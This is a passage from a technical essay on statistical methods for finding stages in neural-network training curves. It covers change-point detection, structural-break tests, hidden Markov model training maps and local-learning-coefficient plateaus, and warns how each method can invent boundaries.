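Many claims about training concern the rate of learning, so the natural model is a series of straight lines that join at the boundaries. Researchers have used piecewise-linear fits to date the formation of induction heads, the parts of a language model that copy earlier text. Changes in slope are harder to fit than changes in level. Maidstone, Fearnhead and Letchford (2017), in *Detecting changes in slope with an L0 penalty*, explain that simple binary segmentation does not work for slopes. Their exact search, CPOP,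 can handle more than 10,000 observations and 100 changes in a few minutes.

*cpop* (Fearnhead and Grose, 2022) extends the software to unevenly spaced data and to noise that varies along the curve. Both matter for training runs, where checkpoints are often spaced logarithmically and the loss may be much noisier early on.

A slope model correctly finds no boundary in a straight line, but it divides a smooth curve into separate stages. Suppose the score follows a parabola, rising as the square of training time from 0 to 1. Fitting K straight pieces to n checkpoints leaves a total squared error of n/(180K⁴) from the curvature. With the same noise and BIC penalty as before, the fit has two stages at 1,000 checkpoints, with the boundary exactly halfway, and three stages at 10,000. But the parabola's slope increases at a constant rate, so no change occurs at the midpoint that would justify a boundary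 there. A slope model should therefore also be compared with a smooth curve, such as an exponential or a power law.

Bayesian methods give probabilities instead of a single best answer. Van den Burg and Williams (2020) describe one such method, Bayesian online change-point detection, in *An Evaluation of Change Point Detection Algorithms*. The algorithm keeps a probability for every possible "run length", the time since the last change. Each new checkpoint either extends the current run or starts a new one, and the algorithm updates the probabilities according to how well each run length predicted the new value.

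Bayesian change-point detection accurately represents uncertainty about when boundaries occur, provided the model is right. The analyst still has to specify beforehand how often changes occur. For example, a prior chance of 1 in 200 per checkpoint implies about five boundaries in 1,000 checkpoints. And if the model requires a constant mean within each segment, it will split a steadily sloping line into several segments and assign high probabilities to the boundaries. Under that model, a 99% posterior probability of "at least one change" is relative only to a flat line, so it doesn't rule out a steady trend with no boundaries.

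### Noise that carries over between checkpoints

The penalties above assume that noise is independent from one checkpoint to the next, which is seldom true of a training curve. If training drifts into slightly worse weights, the loss can stay high for many checkpoints, and a detector can easily wrongly report this stretch as a new level.

The standard simple model for this is first-order autoregression, or AR(1), in which each noise value is φ times the previous one plus an independent random term. For a long segment, the variance of the mean is then (1 + φ)/(1 − φ) times what it would be if the noise values were independent. The last column below gives the false-positive rate when an analyst compares the means of two long segments, split at a boundary chosen in advance, using a test that assumes independence and has a nominal false-positive rate of 5%.

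| Correlation between neighbours | Variance of a mean, relative to independence | Independent points equivalent to 1,000 checkpoints | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000 | 5% |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 538 | 15% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 333 | 26% |
| 0.9 | 19 | 53 | 65% |

Autocorrelation can also shrink the penalty. *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026), a study of change-point detection in ecological monitoring, estimates σ from the differences between neighbouring points, which is sensible because a slow trend hardly affects them. But correlation also makes neighbouring points differ less. At a correlation of 0.9, the method would put σ² at a tenth of its true value and make the BIC penalty ten times too small. On the straight line with 1,000 checkpoints, the smaller penalty alone raises the number of stages from 5 to 11, not counting any false boundaries caused by the noise.

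Smoothing creates the same problem. A moving average over twenty checkpoints gives neighbouring values a correlation of 0.95 even if the original noise was independent. An analyst should therefore run the detector on the raw curve and keep the smoothed one for display.

*Detecting Abrupt Changes in the Presence of Local Fluctuations and Autocorrelated Noise* (Romano, Rigaill and colleagues, 2020) shows the problem in about 4,000 measurements from a probe lowered into a borehole. The signal should jump when the probe passes from one layer of rock to another. A standard detector reported far too many layers. Increasing the penalty, the usual remedy, helped but still left noticeably too many.

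Their own method, DeCAFS, models the noise as AR(1) and lets the underlying level drift in small random movements between jumps. It gives each movement of the level either a penalty proportional to its square or a fixed penalty β, whichever is lower, and reports a change point only where the fixed penalty is lower. With β = 2 log n and 1,000 checkpoints, a change point requires the level to move between neighbouring checkpoints by more than 3.7 times its typical random movement. With default settings, DeCAFS produced a much more plausible set of layers. PELT cannot fit this model because it must score each segment independently, and correlated noise links the segments.

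DeCAFS is suited to testing a claim that something changed suddenly. It would probably treat a real transition spread over fifty checkpoints as drift and report no change-point, so a negative result does not mean that the network stayed the same.

Assuming too much correlation also makes real changes harder to detect. In simulations with independent noise, *An Efficient Likelihood Ratio Test for Online Changepoint Detection* (2026) found that power fell steadily as the assumed correlation rose. Estimates of the correlation from the whole curve tend to be too high, because a real jump makes points on the same side of it look correlated. *Detection and Estimation of Local Signals* (2020) suggests estimating the correlation from a long stretch that appears to have no change points. That advice is sound for training curves if the analyst reports which stretch was used and removes any trend from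 it first.

### Testing a boundary that the data picked

A researcher who has a boundary in mind before seeing the curve can use the Chow test, a standard tool in economics. It compares the error of one model fitted to the whole curve with the error of separate models fitted to the parts before and after the boundary. The test computes a ratio, F, from these errors, and a large enough F is evidence of a change.

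The ordinary threshold for F is valid only if the date did not come from the same curve. Anyone who picks the most promising date has in effect run the test at every date and kept the largest result. Andrews (1993), in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change With Unknown Change Point*, worked out how large that maximum tends to be when nothing changes. The resulting procedure is often called the sup-F test, for the supremum, or largest value, of F. Andrews (2003), in a corrigendum to that paper, gives more accurate thresholds for the 5% level:

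| Parameters that may change | One date, fixed in advance | Search over the middle 70% | Search over the middle 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (such as a level) | 3.79 | 8.68 | 9.71 |
| 2 (such as level and slope) | 5.97 | 11.72 | 12.80 |

An analyst who spots a bend, tests for a change of level there and gets F = 6 would ordinarily report p = 0.014. After a search over the middle 70% of the run, the same F is not significant even at the 10% level, where the threshold is 7.12. (With two parameters, the tabulated statistic is twice F.)

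The search has to leave out both ends of the curve, where one of the segments would contain too few points. *Testing for Structural Stability in the Whole Sample* explains that without this trimming, the statistic grows without limit as the data increase. Researchers usually drop 15% at each end, which is awkward for training runs because many claimed transitions come early. Chen and colleagues analysed 300,000 steps, and the loss dropped between steps 20,000 and 30,000. With evenly spaced checkpoints, a search with the default trimming would start at step 45,000 and miss the drop.

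The choice of test statistic can also determine whether a break is detected. The manual page for *estat sbsingle*, a command in the statistics package Stata, gives an example with 222 quarters of American interest rates. The supremum test detects a break (p = 0.044), with an estimated date at the end of 1980. Two tests that average over all possible dates detect none (p = 0.147 and 0.141). If only the intercept is allowed to change, the estimated date moves to 2001 and the supremum test no longer detects a break either.

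Andrews's thresholds correct for searching over possible change points, but not for using the wrong model. On the straight line with 1,000 checkpoints, the sup-F statistic for a change in level is about 560, far above the threshold of 8.68. The test correctly rejects a constant level, but that is no reason to prefer two levels to a slope.

### Valid p-values after detection

The sup-F test tests for a single break. When a detector returns several boundaries, an analyst may want a p-value for each, but an ordinary test would again not account for the detector selecting the places where the two sides differ most.

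In *Post-Selection Inference for Changepoint Detection Algorithms*, Hyun, Lin and colleagues (2018) set a detector to return two change points in measurements along a human chromosome. Laboratory examination of the chromosomes had found only one, but an ordinary t-test on the false change point gave p = 0.0005.

Their remedy is to compare the observed difference only with other data that would have led the detector to the same boundaries. Suppose the difference in level across a boundary has a standard error of 0.3, and the detector would have placed a boundary there only if the difference exceeded 0.6 in either direction. The observed difference is 0.75, or 2.5 standard errors, so the ordinary p-value is 0.012. But chance alone produces a difference above 0.6 in either direction only 4.6% of the time, and the detector places a boundary only in those cases. The correct p-value is therefore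 0.012/0.046, or about 0.27. A difference of 1.5 would still have a p-value of about 0.00001, so large changes remain significant after the correction.

For the false change point on the chromosome, Hyun and colleagues got corrected p-values of 0.050 and 0.027, depending on what they assumed about the rest of the curve. With two boundaries to test, the threshold is 0.025, so it is not significant under either assumption. The true change point passed easily.

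The first methods of this kind required the comparison data to match the original in the position, order and direction of every detected change. This is stricter than necessary and reduces statistical power. Jewell, Fearnhead and Witten showed in *Testing for a Change in Mean After Changepoint Detection* (2019) that the comparison data need only have a boundary at the place being tested. On another stretch of chromosome with 38 estimated change points, the strict version found 15 significant, while less strict versions found 25 to 27.

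Training curves fit the assumptions of these methods poorly. The proofs assume independent Gaussian noise, and Jewell and colleagues describe extending the methods to CPOP's changes in slope as quite challenging. They also consider the simpler approach of detecting boundaries on the odd-numbered points and testing them on the even-numbered ones. If the noise is correlated, though, each even checkpoint is nearly a copy of its odd neighbours, so the even-numbered points don't provide independent evidence. Testing the boundaries on a replicate run with a different seed is much better.

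None of this justifies dividing the straight line into five stages. The means of neighbouring segments do differ by 0.2, which is more than six standard errors, but a valid p-value for a difference between two segments is not evidence of a boundary between them.

### How far detectors and people agree

Van den Burg and Williams tested change-point detectors on 37 real series, such as oil prices and river levels. They had five data scientists mark the abrupt changes in each series, then ran fourteen methods, including one that always reports no change points. The scores below are for the single-variable series. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of reported change points that are correct with the share of marked change points that the method found.

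| Method | F1 with default settings | F1 with the best settings for each series |
|---|---|---|
| Binary segmentation | 0.698 | 0.873 |
| PELT | 0.674 | 0.864 |
| Bayesian online detection | 0.662 | 0.886 |
| Always "no change points" | 0.645 | 0.645 |
| Robust exact search (RFPOP) | 0.476 | 0.870 |
| Wild binary segmentation | 0.365 | 0.482 |

With default settings, no method was significantly better than always reporting no change. The score for always reporting no change looks high partly because the scoring counts the start of every series as a correct change point. Even so, van den Burg and Williams take the comparison as a sign that many methods report a large number of false positives.

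The right-hand column shows best-case scores, not the scores to expect on new data. Van den Burg and Williams searched over settings (more than 2,400 combinations for RFPOP) and kept whichever agreed best with the human marks. Someone studying a new training run has no such marks to tune against. If they adjust the settings until the boundaries look right, they are fitting them to their own expectations.

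The annotators agreed fairly well. When van den Burg and Williams scored each annotator against the other four, the median F1 was about 0.9. This measure is lenient because a mark counts as a match if it is within five points of any other annotator's mark. On a stricter measure, which compares how two people divide up the whole series, the median was about 0.8. Some annotators found it hard to decide how to mark a change that took several time steps and whether the transition should count as its own segment, and the same question arises when dividing up a training run.

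Annotators may agree on the obvious changes and still differ widely in how many they see. In *Exploring Statistical Change Point Detection Techniques for Performance Anomaly Detection at Mozilla* (2026), eleven people marked changes in software speed across 174 series, and their agreement had a mean F1 of 0.76. The least active marked one or two changes per series on average, and the most active as many as 14. Agreement was lower on the series they found harder. *Evaluating Change Point Detection Methods for Software Performance Regression Analysis* (2026), which gathered five annotations for each of 1,154 series, treats wide disagreement as a sign that the change points may be unstable and subjective.

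Van den Burg and Williams hid the names, dates and values of the series so that annotators could not mark a change just because they knew of an event that should have caused one. A training researcher could easily do the same by asking a colleague to mark boundaries on an unlabelled curve, mixed in with a few curves that have no stages. The colleague's marks are more useful than those of the person who trained the network.

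### Choosing a detector and reporting the result

The right detector depends on the noise and on what the curve would look like between boundaries if the claim were true. Reward curves often have outliers, which a detector with a squared-error cost can wrongly report as short stages. *A computationally efficient nonparametric approach for changepoint detection* (2016) offers a version of PELT that does not assume Gaussian noise.

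| Curve or claim | Suitable method | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Flat levels with jumps, nearly independent noise | PELT with a constant mean | Cuts any slope into steps |
| Flat levels with jumps, noise far from Gaussian | Nonparametric PELT | Correlated noise still creates boundaries |
| Sudden jumps on a drifting level, correlated noise | DeCAFS | Misses gradual transitions |
| Learning speeds up or slows down | CPOP | Cuts smooth bends into straight pieces |
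| One boundary, named before the run | Chow test | Invalid if the date came from the curve |
| One boundary, found by searching | Sup-F test | Cannot see the trimmed ends |
| Boundaries needed while training continues | Bayesian online detection | Depends on the assumed frequency of changes |
| A smooth S-shaped rise | No detector; fit the S-curve and give its midpoint and width | A single date hides how long the rise took |

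For a reader to judge a declared boundary, the report of it should include the following:

- The cost function, the penalty as a number, the shortest segment allowed and the part of the run searched. "We used PELT" leaves all of these open.
- The estimates of σ and of the correlation between neighbouring residuals, and the stretch of the curve that they came from.
- The total cost of the chosen segmentation beside the costs with one boundary fewer, with one more, and for the best smooth curve with none.
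- The number of boundaries across a range of penalties, which Fearnhead and Grose's software can compute in one go.
- The size of each change and the time it took, as well as its date.
- A range for each date. For example, an analyst can list every position that raises the total cost by less than one penalty. On the straight line with 1,000 checkpoints, that range extends more than 100 checkpoints to either side of each boundary, in segments only 200 checkpoints long.

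## Dividing a whole run with a hidden Markov model

A change-point detector divides a single curve, which the analyst has to choose. In *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023) instead fitted one hidden Markov model (HMM) to many properties of the weights across many replicates. An HMM assumes that a run is always in one of a fixed number of unobserved states, each with its own typical measurements. From one checkpoint to the next, the run either stays in its state or moves to another, with probabilities that depend only on the current state.

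### From weights to a training map

The method has five steps:

1. Compute 14 statistics of the weights at each checkpoint. Nine describe how the weights and biases are spread out. One of these is the L2 norm, which measures the weights' overall size. The other five describe what the layers do to their inputs, such as the most that a layer can stretch one.
2. Standardise each statistic within each run, by subtracting its mean over the run and dividing by its standard deviation. Only the first 1,000 checkpoints count towards the mean and standard deviation.
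3. Fit a Gaussian HMM to runs from many seeds. Each state has a mean and a covariance for the 14 statistics, and the fitting algorithm also estimates the probability of every move between states.
4. Repeat with different numbers of states, and keep the number with the lowest BIC on the 20% of runs held out from fitting.
5. Draw the training map, a diagram with a circle for each state and an arrow for each move that at least one run made. Label each arrow with the changes in the three most influential statistics.

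Hu and colleagues then used linear regression to predict each run's convergence time from the share of its checkpoints spent in each state. Convergence time is the first point at which validation accuracy passes a threshold, such as 90%. They call a state a "detour" if some runs converge without visiting it and its regression coefficient is positive, meaning that more time in the state predicts slower convergence.

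### Forks and straight lines across 40 seeds

Hu and colleagues trained 40 replicates in each of six settings. A map is linear if every run passes through the same states in the same order, and forked otherwise. R² is the share of the variation in convergence time that the regression accounts for.

| Setting | Map | R² | States from 14 statistics | States from the L2 norm alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
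| Modular addition | Forked | 0.98 | 6 | 15 |
| Modular addition, stabilised | Linear | 0.51 | 3 | 5 |
| Sparse parities | Forked | 0.96 | 6 | 13 |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | Linear | 0.09 | 5 | 10 |
| CIFAR-100, destabilised | Forked | 0.91 | 5 | 15 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | Linear | 0.05 | 6 | 11 |

In Hu and colleagues' 40 runs on modular addition, the grokking task that Nanda and colleagues studied, every run began in state 1, where it memorised the training examples, and then took one of three routes. Two runs went straight to state 3, where the loss is low, and converged after 1,810 epochs on average. Another 34 went to state 2 and took 2,950 epochs, and the last four went to state 5 and took 5,450. The L2 norm fell by 1.68 standard deviations on the fastest route, between the 0.59 and 2.08 on the other two, and Hu and colleagues therefore call the drop "just-right".

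States 2 and 5 count as detours, although at least 34 of the 40 runs passed through state 2. If only the two fastest runs skipped state 2, it counts as a detour because of those two runs alone. A random sample of ten runs would leave out both 56% of the time, and in those samples state 2 would look like a required part of training.

In sparse parities, the network has to learn which 3 of 40 bits determine the answer. The slower runs passed through an extra state with a higher L2 norm, while the faster ones skipped it and their L2 norm fell. In the two image tasks, the states formed a single path with no detours.

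Hu and colleagues then removed batch normalisation (which rescales the signals inside a network) and residual connections (which let signals bypass layers) from the CIFAR-100 network. The map forked, with 29 runs taking one exit from the first state (mean convergence time 3,530 steps) and 12 taking another (mean 7,260 steps). At least one run took both. In modular addition, they added layer normalisation, another form of rescaling, and cut the batch size from 2,048 to 256. The network converged about 30 times faster, and the forks disappeared. These experiments are the paper's best evidence that forks reflect something real about training, because the forks appeared and disappeared with changes that should affect training stability.

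The maps can also show differences between runs that the loss does not. In five public runs of the language model BERT, two runs took one route and three took another, though their losses fell at nearly the same rate.

The high R² values are weaker evidence than they look. If all runs had the same length and converged on entering their last state, the share of time spent in earlier states would give the convergence time exactly, and a high R² would show only that a state boundary coincides with convergence. Hu and colleagues make clear that the regression describes completed runs and does not forecast convergence. A positive coefficient also means little by itself, because a larger share of time in one state leaves a smaller share for the others. In destabilised CIFAR-100, all five coefficients were positive, but no run can spend a larger share of its time in every state. The useful comparison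 is between coefficients, such as 1.20 for the detour state and 0.28 for the state on the faster route.

### The choices that remain

With an HMM, the analyst no longer divides the run by eye but still chooses the statistics, how to scale them, the number of states and the criterion for picking that number.

The table above shows that the number of states depends on which statistics the analyst uses. In modular addition, all 14 gave 6 states and the L2 norm alone gave 15. One likely reason is that BIC penalizes every added parameter, and each extra state adds more parameters when there are more statistics. Leaving aside the moves between states, a state needs two parameters (a mean and a variance) for one statistic, but 119 for fourteen statistics with unrestricted covariances.

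Rescaling the metrics can make runs look more alike or more different. Hu and colleagues standardised each run against itself, so a run whose L2 norm rises steadily from 10 to 20 looks identical to one whose norm rises steadily from 10 to 100. *PolyPythias* (2025) applied the method to language models and describes standardising across seeds at each checkpoint, which would remove any trend that all seeds share.

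BIC alone is not enough to determine the number of states. In *Selecting the Number of States in Hidden Markov Models*, Pohle, Langrock and colleagues (2017) simulated data with known numbers of states and added complications that the fitted HMM ignored, such as outliers and variation over time. AIC and BIC mostly chose too many states, because the extra states captured structure that the model left out. Pohle and colleagues doubt that any formal criterion works in all cases, and recommend combining the criteria with expert knowledge and checks of the model's fit. *Improved order selection method for hidden Markov models* (2024) adds that HMMs violate the standard assumptions behind both criteria. Calculating BIC on held-out runs does not solve the problem of extra states if those runs share the structure that the model leaves out.

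The same task can also give different numbers of states. The ICLR Blogposts tutorial *How to visualize training dynamics in neural networks* fits an HMM to one run of modular addition and finds three states instead of six, though its network trains on 80% of the examples rather than 30%. The three states roughly match memorisation, generalisation and convergence, even though the HMM used only statistics of the weights. Matching separately measured events is better evidence for a stage than a low BIC.

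### A smooth drift cut into states

An HMM with five states can describe a run only as a sequence of those states. If the weights change smoothly, the HMM still divides the change into discrete stages, much as PELT divided a straight line into five stages in the previous section.

If the L2 norm rises at a constant rate throughout a run, its standardised value goes from −1.73 to 1.73, whatever the original slope. When the run is divided into five equal pieces, the means of neighbouring pieces differ by 0.69. In the first version of their paper, Hu and colleagues reported that the L2 norm changed by 0.64, 0.77, 0.80 and 0.73 between the five CIFAR-100 states. Four real jumps of similar size could also produce those numbers, but a steady rise explains them without any stages. Hu and colleagues describe the CIFAR-100 dynamics as smooth.

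BIC would not prevent this. With very little noise, doubling the number of states on a steady rise halves the spread within each state. Over 1,000 checkpoints, this improves the BIC by 1,386 before accounting for the extra states. Going from five states to ten adds 85 parameters, which worsens the BIC by only 587. When the extra moves between states are also counted, the best number of states by BIC for this featureless line is about 11.

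Agreement across replicates isn't evidence of stages either. If the L2 norm rises in the same way in all 40 runs, the HMM will cut all 40 in the same places, which shows only that the rise doesn't depend on the seed. Smooth, reproducible training should therefore produce the same linear map across seeds.

Physicists have had the same problem. In *A cautious user's guide in applying HMMs to physical systems*, Schweiger, Saurabh and Pressé (2025) fitted HMMs to simulated data from systems that move continuously. The states often reflected the measurement protocol and modelling choices more than the underlying physics. They could also produce reproducible but misleading "intermediate" states by changing how they collected the data.

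### What would support real stages

Forks are better evidence than a linear map because one smooth path shared by all runs cannot produce them. They show that runs differ, but the differences could still be continuous. In modular addition, convergence was slower when the L2 norm fell either too little or too much. A smooth U-shaped relationship would also produce this pattern, and an HMM would still divide the runs into groups. An analyst can check by plotting the size of the drop in L2 norm for all 40 runs. The plot would support three routes if the runs formed three separate clusters, but not if they formed one broad spread.

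Unequal dwell times (the time runs spend in each state) can also help identify real stages, because a steady drift gives roughly equal ones. But evenly spaced stages also give roughly equal dwell times, and a smooth curve that slows down gives a long final state. So the analyst should also measure how much the statistics change within states. When an HMM divides a steady rise over 1,000 checkpoints into five states, 99.6% of the rise happens within them. If a run has real plateaus separated by jumps, most of the change happens at the boundaries.

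An HMM assumes that the chance of leaving a state is the same at every checkpoint, which can be checked against the spread of dwell times across seeds. If that chance is 1 in 200, about 5% of runs will leave within 10 checkpoints and another 5% will stay for more than 600. Hu and colleagues report that the CIFAR-100 runs spent only slightly different amounts of time in each state. This regularity fits a shared drift much better than random switching between states, though there could still be stages if a fixed training schedule set their timing.

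The most direct test is to compare how well an HMM and a model with continuous states predict held-out runs. On the noiseless rise with 1,000 checkpoints, a five-state HMM predicts the next value with a typical error of 0.2 standard deviations, while repeating the last value gives an error of 0.0035. Hu and colleagues say that their HMMs generally predict the next measurements, but the baselines they report also have discrete states. One is k-means clustering, which ignores the order of the checkpoints, and the other is an HMM on the L2 norm alone. They acknowledge that their method assumes discrete dynamics, and suggest trying an autoregressive HMM, which lets the measurements change smoothly within a state. If that model predicts as well with one state as with five, the other four are unnecessary.

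Later work also treats shared maps as evidence of stages. In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, Elgaar and Amiri (2026) trained small language models on the same text in four different orders, one random and three sorted by linguistic features such as word frequency. They fitted HMMs with 1 to 20 states jointly to runs from all four orders of their smallest model, and both AIC and BIC selected five states. Because the orders shared a map and differed mainly in how long they spent in each state, they concluded that data order changes the time spent in each phase without creating new phases. They argue that truly different training paths would have produced different moves between states. This is reasonable evidence that the runs followed a similar path at different speeds, but a smooth path would give the same result, and comparing HMMs with different numbers of states cannot rule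 that out.

*Latent States in Neural Networks* (Guan, 2026) includes a control that studies of training runs could copy. Guan fitted HMMs to the weights of separate classifiers, each trained on a successive period of Reddit posts or Yelp reviews, rather than to checkpoints from one run. The fitted HMMs had 11 states for 35 periods of Reddit data and 16 for 56 periods of Yelp data, though one of the 16 was never used. Guan did not allow returns to earlier states, so the maps of transitions between states had to be linear.

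Classifiers did better on data from other periods in their own state than on data from other states. But when Guan cut the timeline into equal slices instead, most of this advantage remained:

| Data | Advantage with HMM states (F1) | Advantage with equal slices (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts | 0.1092 | 0.1041 |
| Yelp reviews | 0.0184 | 0.0167 |

The HMM's extra advantage was statistically significant but small. Guan attributes this to a few large shifts that dominate each timeline, so that almost any division separates the periods before and after them. Gradual change would also favour equal slices, because periods close together in time resemble each other. When Guan compared only pairs of periods equally far apart, pairs in the same state still had an advantage, though a smaller one (0.0270 for Reddit and 0.0056 for Yelp), so closeness in time does not explain all of the advantage.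 The equivalent control for training runs is to cut each run into as many equal slices as the HMM has states and report how much better the HMM's boundaries predict whatever the stages are supposed to explain.

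## Dividing a run by plateaus in a complexity curve

*The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) divides a run using a single curve, the estimated local learning coefficient (LLC), rather than the many weight statistics an HMM uses. It places boundaries where the curve goes flat. Unlike the progress measures for grokking, the LLC can be estimated without knowing how the finished network solves its task. But researchers still have to choose settings for the estimate and for the rule that decides what counts as flat.

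### What the LLC measures

Consider all the weights close to the current ones whose loss is at most ε higher. As ε shrinks, the volume of this region shrinks too, and the LLC, written λ, describes how fast. Leaving out a logarithmic factor,

$$V(\varepsilon)\approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}$$

For a single weight w with loss w², the region runs from −√ε to √ε. Making ε 100 times smaller makes the region 10 times smaller, so λ = 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the same change in ε makes the region only about 3.2 times smaller, so λ = 1/4. A weight that doesn't affect the loss adds nothing to λ.

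When the loss is a sum of such terms, their contributions to the LLC add up. A network with d weights that all affect the loss quadratically has an LLC of d/2, and each unused weight lowers it by 1/2. The LLC is therefore roughly half the number of weights that matter, though weights that matter only slightly count for less. The steepness of a quadratic loss makes no difference, since 100w² also gives λ = 1/2.

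### Estimating it by sampling

Nobody can measure this volume directly in millions of dimensions. Researchers instead sample weights w near the checkpoint w* and see how much worse they do on average:

$$\hat\lambda(w^*)=n\beta\,\big[\,\text{average sampled loss}-\text{loss at }w^*\,\big]$$

They sample from a distribution that favours low loss and closeness to the checkpoint:

$$p(w)\propto \exp\!\Big(-n\beta\,\ell_n(w)-\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w-w^*\rVert^2\Big)$$

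Here ℓₙ is the loss on n examples, β is the inverse temperature and γ is the localisation strength. If γ is negligible and the loss is quadratic in d weights, the average excess loss is d/(2nβ), so the estimator correctly returns d/2.

The sampler, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, starts at the checkpoint. Each step moves the weights in a direction that lowers the loss on a small batch of examples, pulls them back towards the checkpoint and adds random noise. Hoogland and colleagues ran 20 chains of 200 steps at every checkpoint of their main language model, which took about 200 GPU-hours in total.

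| Setting | What it controls | How it can fail | Value for the language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step size | Length of each move | Too small, and the chain does not converge | 0.001 |
| Inverse temperature (as nβ) | Preference for low loss | Too high for the step size, and the estimate explodes | 21.7 |
| Localisation γ | Pull towards the checkpoint | Too weak, and the chain escapes to better weights | 100 |

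Hoogland and colleagues recommend tuning these settings on the final checkpoint and then checking them on some earlier ones, where the chains can be less stable. They also reuse the same random noise at every checkpoint, which makes the curve smoother, though the difference is barely noticeable except late in training.

The settings also affect what the estimate measures. For a loss of aw² in one direction, the formula gives a contribution of

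$$\frac{n\beta a}{2n\beta a+\gamma}$$

In theory this should be 0.5 for any positive a. With the values in the table, it is 0.49 for a = 100, 0.15 for a = 1 and 0.002 for a = 0.01. The estimate therefore depends partly on steepness, which does not affect the true LLC. It can rise because directions that already affected the loss became steeper, even if no new directions began to affect it.

### Estimates away from a minimum

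The theory defines the LLC at a local minimum, a point where no small change to the weights lowers the loss. A network in the middle of training is usually not at such a point, but the method requires an estimate at every checkpoint.

Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge that estimating the LLC away from a minimum violates the theory's conditions, but they defend the practice empirically. The estimator's inventors had recovered the correct value at weights found by ordinary training, which may not have been exact minima. Chen, Lau and colleagues had obtained sensible results further from a minimum in their small network with polygon solutions. Hoogland and colleagues' own estimates for the transformers were stable throughout training when localisation was strong enough. They call the theoretical explanation an open problem, and speculate that the estimator may return the LLC of a different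 function that has a critical point at the current weights.

Stability is weak support, because strong localisation would keep the sampler from moving and make almost any estimate stable. A slope in the loss can also bias the estimate. Where the loss has a gradient of length g and no curvature, the estimator returns −(nβ)²g²/γ, although a true LLC can't be negative. With the settings above and g = 1, the bias is −4.7. A network on a steep part of the loss can therefore look simpler than it is, and its estimated complexity can rise only because the slope levels off. Plotting the gradient's length beside the LLC would show whether this could explain a particular boundary.

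### From the curve to the boundaries

To find boundaries, Hoogland and colleagues smooth the LLC curve with a Gaussian process, which fits a smooth curve without fixing its shape in advance. They then calculate its slope with respect to the logarithm of training time and declare a boundary where the slope is zero. If a plateau interrupts a rise or a fall without the slope reaching zero, they declare a boundary where the slope is below a chosen tolerance and closer to zero than at neighbouring points.

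They list four choices that affect the result: the spacing of the checkpoints, the amount of smoothing, whether to differentiate with respect to time or its logarithm, and the tolerance. Once an analyst has fixed these, the procedure needs no further human judgement.

These choices do not affect all boundaries equally. The slope in logarithmic time is t times the slope in ordinary time, so both are zero at the same steps. For a given smoothed curve, a peak or trough is therefore a boundary on either axis and at any tolerance. A plateau partway up a rise is much less secure. Suppose the LLC follows

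$$\lambda(t)=50\,(1-e^{-t/200})+100\,(1-e^{-t/20{,}000})$$

Both terms start rising at step 0, one quickly and one slowly. In logarithmic time, the slope peaks at 19 near step 200, dips to 6.3 near step 1,100 and peaks again at 37 at step 20,000. A tolerance of 7 therefore gives a boundary near step 1,100, although nothing in the formula changes there, and a tolerance of 6 gives none. In ordinary time, the slope falls throughout, so there is no dip and no boundary at any tolerance.

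Hoogland and colleagues declared four boundaries in each of two networks. In each network, two of the boundaries are peaks or troughs, and the other two are plateaus of this less secure kind.

### Five stages in a language model

The first network was a two-layer transformer with about 3 million weights, trained on ordinary text. After finding the boundaries, Hoogland and colleagues looked for changes in what the network did and how it worked. The LLC changes below come from the first version of their paper, from February 2024.

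| Stage | Steps | Change in LLC | What they found |
|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | +26.4 | The network learns which token tends to follow which |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | +22.5 | It begins to use word position and learns common sequences of three or four tokens |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | −1.6 | Two components increasingly attend to the previous token |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | +8.6 | This continues, and induction heads form |
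| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | +1.8 | No significant change |

The first boundary has the best support. The network's predictions came closest to simple pair frequencies at around step 900. Removing its information about word position made almost no difference until then, but made its predictions worse afterwards. Both measurements are independent of the LLC and changed direction near the boundary. The LLC curve alone would be weak evidence for this boundary, because the boundary is a plateau within a rise.

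The boundary at step 8,500 separates LM3 from LM4 less cleanly. Attention to the previous token increased across both stages, and the components that later became the induction circuit had already begun to work together in LM2. The formation of induction heads, which other researchers have also found, distinguishes LM4 from LM3. The fall in the LLC during LM3 remains unexplained, and Hoogland and colleagues suggest only that it may involve interactions between components.

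LM3 is also the stage that smoothing could most easily erase. It covers just 0.12 of a decade on a logarithmic axis, and the LLC falls by only 1.6 during it. Smoothing strong enough to remove this dip would leave at most one plateau between LM2 and LM4.

Replicate runs make noise an unlikely explanation for the dip. Hoogland and colleagues trained the network with five seeds and found LM1 to LM4 in every run. In three runs, the procedure also divided LM5 into further stages. They draw no conclusion from these extra stages because the LLC estimates are noisy late in training, and they used fewer sampling chains for the additional runs. The first four stages are therefore reproducible across these seeds under this procedure, but the total number of stages varies.

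### Five stages in a regression model

The second network was a small transformer that had to work out a linear rule from examples in its input. Each input came with a different rule, so the network could not store the answer in its weights.

| Stage | Steps | Change in LLC | What they found |
|---|---|---|---|
| LR1 | 0–1,000 | +21.4 | The network learns the best guess that ignores the examples |
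| LR2 | 1,000–40,000 | +149 | It learns to use the examples |
| LR3 | 40,000–126,000 | −12.3 | It gets worse on unusually large inputs, and many scaling weights in the final layer go to zero |
| LR4 | 126,000–320,000 | −44.1 | Both trends continue, and more scaling weights go to zero in earlier layers |
| LR5 | 320,000–500,000 | +3.6 | No significant change |

All five stages appeared in all five replicates, with very little variation. The boundaries at steps 1,000 and 40,000 are also clearly visible in the loss, but those at 126,000 and 320,000 have much less independent support. The same main developments occur in LR3 and LR4, so the boundary between them mostly marks a change in how quickly the network simplified.

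There is very little evidence that LR5 is a distinct stage. Hoogland and colleagues found no new behaviour or structure in it, and the LLC rose by only 3.6, while the standard deviation across estimates repeated with different seeds was 4.2, averaged over training. The network may have changed in some way they did not measure, and they say that their list isn't exhaustive. But if nothing else changed, LR5 is only a stretch of the LLC curve.

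For the other stages, the agreement with behaviour is evidence, but Hoogland and colleagues chose separately for each network what to measure, so the agreement should be compared with what would be expected by chance.

### Boundaries that curvature missed

Hoogland and colleagues also compared the LLC with measures based on the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which describes curvature. In the regression model, the Hessian's trace and largest eigenvalue revealed only one of the four boundaries.

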